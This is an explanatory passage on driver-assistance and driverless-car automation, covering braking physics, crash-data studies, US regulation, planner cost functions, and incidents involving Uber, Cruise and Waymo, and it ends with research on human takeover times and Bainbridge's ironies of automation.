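Both of those systems help a driver who is already steering or braking. Automatic emergency braking acts when the driver has done nothing, or too little. Cameras, often with radar, watch the road ahead, and a computer triggers the brakes when the risk passes set thresholds, as AAA (2024), the American motoring association, describes it. Carmakers usually train the software that recognises cars and pedestrians on labelled images, so this is a place where machine learning is already common. The basic quantity behind the braking decision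 is simple:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. Braking at 8 metres per second every second, it stops in 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 12 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 21 metres first, and so has to notice a stationary car when it is at least 33 metres, or 2.4 seconds, away. A computer that reacts at once could wait to brake until the car is 12 metres, or 0.87 seconds, away.

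Waiting gives the driver a chance to act first, but the faster the car is going, the earlier the computer must brake to prevent a crash. At 100 km/h, it must brake at least 1.7 seconds before impact. A swerve takes about one second at any speed, assuming the car must move 2 metres sideways and accelerates sideways at 4 m/s². So at 50 km/h the computer can wait until a swerve would probably fail, but at 100 km/h it must brake while an attentive driver could still be about to change lanes.

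| Full braking starts | Result from 50 km/h | Result from 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds before impact | Stops 16 metres short | Stops 7 metres short |
| 1 second before impact | Stops 2 metres short | Hits at 65 km/h |
| 0.6 seconds before impact | Hits at 28 km/h | Hits at 81 km/h |

These figures assume a stationary obstacle, a dry road and brakes that reach full force instantly, though real brakes take a few tenths of a second. Even late braking can help, since a crash at 28 km/h is much less violent than one at 50 km/h.

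Time to collision can be long even when two vehicles are dangerously close, a weakness shared by the similar calculation in the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS. A car following 5 metres behind another at the same speed has no closing speed, so the formula gives an infinite time, although the driver could do little if the leading car braked. Designers therefore add other measures, such as how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash. They also tend to make the car respond in stages, beginning with a sound and a light.

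### What the crash records show

The largest studies of emergency braking come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US government. Its 2025 paper, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

Police reports do not include how far each car had driven, so the researchers compared how often vehicles ran into the one ahead with how often they were hit from behind. Emergency braking should reduce only the first number. Vehicles with the system hit the one ahead 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For vehicles without it, the ratio was 0.76. The ratio was thus 58 per cent lower with the system, or 49 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 50) after adjusting for factors such as the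 driver's age, the weather and the model year.

This method could overstate the benefit of emergency braking if the system makes cars stop more abruptly and other drivers run into them more often as a result. A later check suggests that any such bias is small. NHTSA's *PARTS* reports that a study using vehicles' actual mileage found a 50 per cent reduction, against 48 per cent with the crash-based method.

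The systems have also improved, with the reduction rising from 46 per cent in 2015–2017 models to 52 per cent in 2021–2023 models. They were less effective in the dark, on wet roads and on bends, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a bus. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a larger effect, 55 per cent, for rear-end crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. Neither study could establish whether the system was on at the time of the crash, so both measure the benefit of having it fitted.

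Results for pedestrians are much weaker. The first study found 9 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, with an interval from 3 to 14 per cent. Before adjustment, the raw counts showed a 26 per cent reduction. The later study estimated a 10 per cent reduction for fatal and serious injuries, but there were too few such crashes to rule out no effect. A 2022 IIHS study found 25 to 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no benefit on unlit roads at night. In the United States, 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

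### Braking for nothing

Any one driver is very unlikely to be in a rear-end crash, even though such crashes are common nationally. American police recorded nearly 2.2 million involving light vehicles in 2019, when Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles. That is one for every 1.5 million miles, a distance that would take an ordinary driver more than a century to cover. A system that braked when there was no danger once in 100,000 miles would do so 15 times for each of those crashes. Counting near misses as genuine emergencies would lower that ratio, but the problem is still the same one Patriot crews faced when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles.

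The largest American investigation of false braking began in February 2022, when NHTSA responded to complaints from owners of Honda CR-Vs and Accords that their cars had braked with nothing ahead. In April 2024, NHTSA widened the investigation to about 3 million vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. The regulator's file, reproduced in autoevolution's *NHTSA Upgrades Probe Into Inadvertent AEB Allegations*, lists 1,294 complaints and 93 incidents with injuries. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations, according to NHTSA's summary, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*.

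That is roughly one complaint for every 2,300 vehicles, but complaints are a poor guide to how often the brakes activate by mistake, because many drivers whose cars brake unexpectedly without a crash probably tell nobody. When NHTSA opened a second investigation in March 2024, covering 250,712 Honda Insights and Passports, it had 46 complaints (Claims Journal, 2024). By the time it upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, the last step before a possible recall, Honda had acknowledged 412 related reports (Accardi, in *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes*).

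Carmakers have recalled vehicles for similar faults. In 2015 Honda recalled some Acuras whose systems could mistake a metal fence or guardrail for an obstacle. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false warnings and braking, then corrected the fault with another update.

### The American standard

Most American cars got automatic emergency braking through a voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016. They fulfilled it this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The standard was low, since a car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, even if it still hit the target.

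Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) asks for much more. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets these main requirements:

- The system must warn the driver and brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian at speeds from 10 to 73 km/h.
- In track tests, the car must not touch the target. For a vehicle ahead, the tests go up to 100 km/h (62 mph), and the pedestrian tests take place in both daylight and darkness.
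- The car must not brake sharply in two tests for false alarms, one with a steel plate on the road and one with a gap between parked cars.
- The system must alert the driver when it malfunctions.
- Carmakers may not fit a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, except for law enforcement. A towing mode may disable it as a side effect.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million. It expected most cars to need only better software, and 5 per cent to need an extra radar.

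Carmakers objected mainly to the no-contact rule. They argued that existing technology could not meet it reliably at high speed, and that cars would have to brake earlier than drivers expect, which could cause rear-end crashes. The 2023 proposal set the top test speed at 80 km/h if the driver did not brake at all, and 100 km/h if the driver braked too weakly. From 80 km/h, full braking has to start 1.4 seconds before impact, when a driver could still swerve, which gives the carmakers' argument some support. But this calculation does not show how often a good system would misjudge the situation, and neither side has published a reliable rate of false braking.

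The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified parts of the text and refused several other changes. It then delayed the clarifications under the new administration's freeze on regulations (NHTSA, 2025). The Alliance had already challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025 (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025). The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

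On 24 November 2026, two and a half years after adopting its automatic emergency braking standard, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the extension is a proposal, open for comment for 60 days, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its risks.

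Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of emergency braking and carmakers had more than five years to prepare. The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence for this, since a car can meet the voluntary pledge and still fall far short of the standard. The group's argument about the harm of waiting is stronger. If the standard would save 362 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean about 720 more deaths, though fewer if many cars meet the standard early.

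### Cruise control and lane keeping

Adaptive cruise control keeps the speed the driver has set when the road is clear, and keeps a gap when there is a slower car ahead. The driver usually chooses the gap from a few settings, and the computer measures it in seconds. A two-second gap is 60 metres at 30 metres per second and 30 metres at 15 metres per second.

Cruise control brakes gently for comfort, typically slowing the car by no more than about 3.5 metres per second each second on a motorway, which is not enough for an emergency. If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, two seconds apart, and the leading driver brakes at 8 metres per second each second, the leading car stops in 56 metres. The following car then has 116 metres in which to stop. Under cruise control's gentler braking it needs 129 metres, so it would hit the other car at about 33 km/h. A driver who is watching the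 road and can brake as hard as the one ahead has about two seconds to react, the length of the gap. If the driver doesn't react in time, the car has to rely on emergency braking.

Lane systems use a camera to find the painted lines. In *Real-World Analysis of Fatal Run-Out-of-Lane Crashes*, Wiacek, Fikentscher and colleagues distinguish systems that warn the driver, systems that steer a drifting car back and systems that hold it in the lane continuously. Steering back is a triggered response, while lane centring holds a target value. A car half a metre from the line and drifting sideways at half a metre per second will cross it in a second. The system steers lightly enough for the driver to overpower it, and usually does nothing if the driver has signalled a lane change.

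PARTS found that warnings alone had no clear effect on crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Systems that steered reduced these crashes by about 5 per cent (interval 3 to 8), and adding lane centring made no clear difference. Drivers may have switched many of these systems off, and the crash reports did not record whether the road had usable markings. For fatal crashes of this kind, NHTSA estimated a 24 per cent reduction, but the interval was wide (2 to 42 per cent), so the true benefit could be very small. The US safety-rating programme was due to add lane keeping and pedestrian braking for 2026 models, but NHTSA (2025) postponed the change by a year.

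### Why drivers accepted this

Drivers handed over these tasks with little public argument. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, describes emergency braking as a feature "we now tend to take for granted". Safety cannot fully explain this acceptance, because American drivers objected to another device that would have saved lives. Many cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. So many owners complained that in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring the device.

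On any trip, the seat-belt interlock could stop drivers from doing something they wanted to do. Anti-lock brakes and stability control help drivers do what they are already trying to do. Emergency braking can override the driver's use of the pedals, but it seldom does, and drivers almost never want to hit the car in front. These three systems also intervene only briefly, then return control to the driver.

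Speed limits are a harder case because many drivers exceed them on purpose. A driver who would welcome help in stopping for a child may still resent a car that resists when they choose to drive 10 km/h over the limit. Europe's rules for new cars include technology that prompts speeding drivers to slow down, but NHTSA left it out of its automatic braking proposal, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023).

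The way these systems were introduced probably also helped people accept them. Carmakers first sold most of them as options on expensive cars, and regulators made them compulsory only after they were common. After a Swedish magazine's testers rolled a small Mercedes A-Class in a swerve test in 1997, Mercedes made stability control standard on the model, so buyers first encountered it as a fix for a known danger. Few buyers chose or saw the threshold at which their car would act. Other road users, including the driver behind a car that brakes when nothing is in its way, had no choice about the systems.

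## What changes when a car is given only a destination?

Emergency braking and cruise control help someone who is driving. The passenger of a driverless taxi gives only an address, and the car's software chooses the lanes and speeds and decides when to overtake or give way.

### From an address to a path

The software first searches for a route on a map that also shows lanes, kerbs, signals and signs. The ride-hailing company Uber made its maps by having people drive a car with sensors along each street, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Once the car is moving, the software repeats three steps, typically about ten times a second.

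1. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "cyclist". Most driverless cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks trained on labelled examples do much of this work.
2. Prediction estimates where each object could go in the next few seconds. A car in a traffic lane will probably follow the lane, while a pedestrian at a kerb may wait or step out.
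3. Planning generates many possible paths, discards any that break a firm rule, and scores the rest with a cost function. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the cycle repeats with new measurements.

An invented example shows how the scoring works. A car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line, which drivers may not cross. Its planner adds up four penalties:

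cost = 10 × risk + 5 × seconds over the line + 1 × discomfort + w × seconds of delay

| Path | Risk | Seconds over the line | Discomfort | Delay | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow until the road widens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Overtake across the line | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 43 | 45 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 121 | 122 |

The car waits behind the cyclist when w = 1 and crosses the line to overtake when w = 2, with the choice changing at about w = 1.7. Changing a prediction can have the same effect as changing the weight. If the software predicted that the car would be stuck for 40 seconds, the penalty for following would be 50 even with w = 1, and the car would overtake.

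Designers could forbid the car to cross the line. That removes the second path, but if w were above about 5.8, the car would then squeeze past the cyclist, which is the most dangerous choice. The ban is therefore safe only with a sensible weight on delay or a minimum distance from cyclists.

### When nobody writes the weights

Engineers can avoid choosing every weight by training a neural network on recordings of human driving. In the simplest method, they show the network a recorded scene and adjust its internal numbers, θ, until its path is close to the one the driver took:

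choose θ to minimise the average of ‖network's path − driver's path‖²

Drivers balance delay against danger when they overtake a cyclist. The network learns to reproduce that balance, but no single number in it represents how much danger is acceptable to save a second.

When a network learns by copying good drivers, a small steering error puts the car somewhere those drivers rarely go. The network has few examples to follow there, so its next error may be larger. In 2018 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, trained a network on about 30 million examples and found that imitation alone was not enough. Its researchers added artificial mistakes for the network to recover from, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Engineers can also let a network practise in simulation, but then they must define a reward, which is a cost function with the sign reversed.

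Engineers can find and remove a written rule more easily than a habit that a network has learned. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to delete a feature that let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. If a network had learned to do this from human drivers, the engineers would have had to change its training and then test whether the habit was gone.

Tesla switched in 2024 to a network that turns camera images into driving commands. Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, also builds its software around a single learned model. Waymo uses large learned models too, but it described a more divided system in late 2025, with explicit records of objects and roads and a separate layer that checks each planned path. The companies therefore differ mainly in how much structure engineers keep around the learned parts.

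### Where the car may drive, and what it does when stuck

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on a scale published by the engineering body SAE. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that such a car does all the driving, but only within specific areas or conditions, and must handle its own failures and stop safely without a driver. Those areas and conditions are its operating domain. For Uber's test cars in Arizona, the domain was a set of mapped routes at up to 45 mph, excluding highways, heavy rain and snow. The software limited automated driving to the mapped routes, but the person in the driver's seat had to judge the weather.

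The usual fallback is to stop at the roadside if the car can reach it, or in the lane if it can't. This triggered response relies on the assumption that a stationary car does little harm.

A car can also contact a remote assistant when its software can't reliably decide what to do. The assistant answers a question or suggests a path, while the software continues to steer and brake. Remote driving is harder because radio links add delay, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay. Remote assistance is therefore useful when a car has stopped at a confusing scene, but of little use in the last second before a crash.

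### The size of the service and its crash record

Waymo's driverless taxi service was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day. Waymo's competitors include Tesla and Amazon's Zoox.

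Waymo also publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly all of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, whoever was at fault. The approximate counts are:

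| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| A pedestrian is injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. They did not correct the rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes that set off an airbag.

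Waymo has an interest in the result, and Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates called an earlier edition of the analysis incomplete. But companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo lists the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.

The human benchmark is the least certain part of the comparison. Waymo's rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the estimated reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and a still large 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Some of that gap may reflect how police record crashes rather than how people drive.

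Waymo's injury figures are also lower because its cars often drive empty. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be injured. This probably does not explain most of the reduction, since crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by just as much, and injuries to pedestrians fell by more.

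Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a useful comparison of deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over the distance they have driven. The comparison also leaves out incidents such as blocking an ambulance or passing a school bus, unless somebody is hurt in a crash.

### Tempe, 2018: a second without braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. NTSB reconstructed what the software had recorded:

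| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Held back from emergency braking for one second |
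| 0.2 | A collision that it could not avoid | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

The sensors detected her in good time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

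The car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly braking could increase. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, so better prediction would have been enough to save her.

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake violently for things that were not there. The software suppressed braking for that second while it checked the hazard or the employee took over, but it did not alert the employee when the delay began. Afterwards it could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the crash altogether, not to make the impact less severe. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph.

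Uber's system had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The two systems' radars could interfere, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

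The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber relied on her to handle the emergencies in which its software held back from braking hard. Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable.

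### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to move out of the lane. It was also no longer tracking the woman, so it planned a path to the kerb as if nobody were there. A human driver might not have been able to see her either, but would have known that someone had just gone under the car.

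Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback because it lowers the risk of a second crash. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after more kinds of collision instead of pulling over. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only a few million miles without drivers, too few to reveal such a rare fault reliably.

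California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the company had not been open about the dragging, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### School buses: two reasonable aims

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus in 2025, then drove around the front of it, near students getting off.

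NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had programmed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and to move the car out of the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

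This resembles the cyclist example, in which the car's choice changed because its prediction changed. Here the software ranked a courtesy to the bus above a rule that protects children. Waymo corrected the ranking between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Austin's school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving and leaving. NHTSA official Topka asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo would comply. The company refused, and five more violations had followed its first changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

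On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle on the road to stop for a school bus. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had waited for human approval, as the Patriot missile system does in semi-automatic mode. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus, according to the NTSB. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistants.

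Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported that the NTSB is also examining an incident from 25 March. On 6 November NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

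Both statements can be true. The fault was active for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA had about a year afterwards to collect incidents, so most could have come after the fix even if the rate had fallen. Some of the later incidents also had different causes, such as the assistant's mistake in January. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so the rate cannot be calculated. The evidence does show that the update did not end the problem. The safety researcher Philip Koopman had already reached that conclusion when NTSB began its investigation, as he wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

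In another case near a school, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries. NTSB put the car's speed at 17 mph before it braked. Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time of the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it does not settle whether the car should have been going more slowly, given the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles that NHTSA noted nearby.

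### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

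According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), the first traffic signals failed at about noon, but the cars had little trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose sharply. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

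Waymo has not disclosed how many assistants it had, but invented numbers show how a queue can form. Suppose 20 assistants each take 15 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 80 a minute. If each of the 829 cars requests help once every 20 minutes, about 41 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants can keep up. If each car requests help after every five minutes of driving, the assistants fall behind until the average wait reaches about five minutes, and the cars spend about half their time stopped. A staffing level that works on an ordinary day can fail when one event causes every car to need help at once.

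SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation planning authority, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than vehicles, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

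Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. In some places the cars blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that they could be hard to free if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent. An assistant who sends one car forward may not know that another car has to move first.

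Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer questions. These changes are specific to power cuts, but an earthquake could block roads and disrupt the phone network at the same time. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

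### In what sense does the car have an objective?

A Phalanx gun has one way to protect its ship, and its computer does not switch to another method if the gun jams. A driverless car plans a different route when a street is closed, and it can wait, overtake or turn off when it is stuck behind a cyclist. The car has an objective in the practical sense that its software switches between methods to reach the same result, which does not require wishes or a will.

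The airliner's flight management computer also has an objective in this sense, since it recalculates speeds to keep the cost of a flight low. But it chooses only among speeds and heights, and the airline pays for both the fuel and the time. A car chooses among different kinds of action, and many of the resulting risks and delays fall on cyclists, children and ambulance crews who gave it no instructions. The passenger sets only the destination, while the company sets the weights or selects the driving examples and rewards used in their place.

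In Miller's scheme, a subordinate that cannot achieve its goal must report that. The cars in the San Francisco blackout did report, but the assistants could not answer in time. The only person Uber's car could report to was an employee who was looking away.

Giving a car objectives also makes it harder to test. An engineer can test an emergency brake by setting up obstacles and checking when it acts, although the range of obstacles is large. To test a planner, the engineer has to set up situations in which its aims conflict, and there are far more of those. Any change to perception or prediction can alter which aim prevails, so after its August update Waymo would have needed to test its cars around school buses again, even though the update was about predicting what other road users would do.

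## Can a person supervise, or take over, in the time available?

Uber relied on an employee to brake when its software did not, the Army relied on Patriot crews in 2003 to question a wrong classification, and Boeing relied on pilots to counter MCAS within seconds. This reliance failed at least once in each case, and people died. Whether it is reasonable depends on how quickly people can step in, how well they do it, and how hours of watching a reliable machine affect them.

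### Four steps and how long they take

To intervene, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Most of the data on how long this takes come from drivers in simulators, where researchers can easily record when someone brakes or steers.

People notice a problem quickly when an alarm sounds. In a typical simulator experiment, drivers look up within about a second and have their hands on the wheel within about a second more. Without an alarm, people can take far longer, as did the airline pilots who needed 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated.

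Understanding takes longer. Researchers at Delft University of Technology showed people short films of traffic and then asked them to reconstruct the scene. The viewers needed about 7 to 12 seconds to place the surrounding cars correctly, and about 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. Deciding has no visible start or end, so experimenters rarely time it separately. The action usually takes a fraction of a second, but the machinery may take several seconds to respond, as when a jet engine builds up thrust from idle.

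| Situation | Time available | Time people take |
|---|---|---|
| Launching one missile at an attacker flying at 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 9 to 20 seconds aboard USS Carney |
| Launching the first of two at an attacker flying at 900 m/s | 16 seconds | 9 to 20 seconds, if the crew is as fast |
| Obeying a TCAS instruction to climb or descend | 35 seconds | 5 seconds to begin, if pilots follow the procedure |
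| Countering the original MCAS before it reached full movement | 10 seconds | Boeing assumed 4, but one of its test pilots took more than 10 |
| Taking over a car that gives 7 seconds' notice | 7 seconds | 2.7 seconds on average to brake or steer |
| Braking at 30 m/s for a wall that appears 60 metres ahead | An eighth of a second | About 0.9 seconds at best |

Pilots have plenty of time to respond to TCAS because it does most of the assessing of the situation and choosing of a response, so they only have to carry out a practised action. The car handover leaves less spare time than it seems to, because the 2.7 seconds covers only the time to the driver's first movement.

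### Hands on the wheel

The 2.7-second average comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time is measured from when the alert sounds or the hazard appears until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The experiments produced 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest was for drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

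The researchers also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at a screen with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
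| An alert by sound or vibration instead of a light alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for types of alert each come from five or fewer experiments. It is probably a good sign that drivers respond more slowly when they have a longer time budget, since they use the spare time to check their mirrors and settle into position. A very fast takeover may be a panicked swerve. An earlier review of eleven experiments found that takeovers with longer budgets were slower but better, and concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. Liang (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the finding about quality as well, but they measured only takeover time.

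After taking over, drivers need more time to drive steadily again. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, their steering took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 82 metres in the average takeover time and more than a kilometre in 35 seconds.

Average response times are also a poor guide to the drivers most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. Some participants never responded, and the averages exclude them. If one driver in 1,000 is asleep when the car requests a takeover, a million requests will produce 1,000 failures, even if everyone else reacts quickly. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where nobody could be hurt and participants often expected something to happen.

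### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the person who has to take over from an automated system is often badly prepared to do so. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied operators of industrial plants, argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. These tasks include taking over when the automation fails.

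Taking over control needs skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of monitoring, the expert may control the process like a novice. The task is also harder than usual, because something is likely to be wrong with the plant when the operator takes over. The first generation of supervisors could draw on skills they had gained by working manually, but Bainbridge doubted that their successors would have them.

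Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that those in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once has minimal information to work from. Good automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the fault until the automation can no longer compensate.

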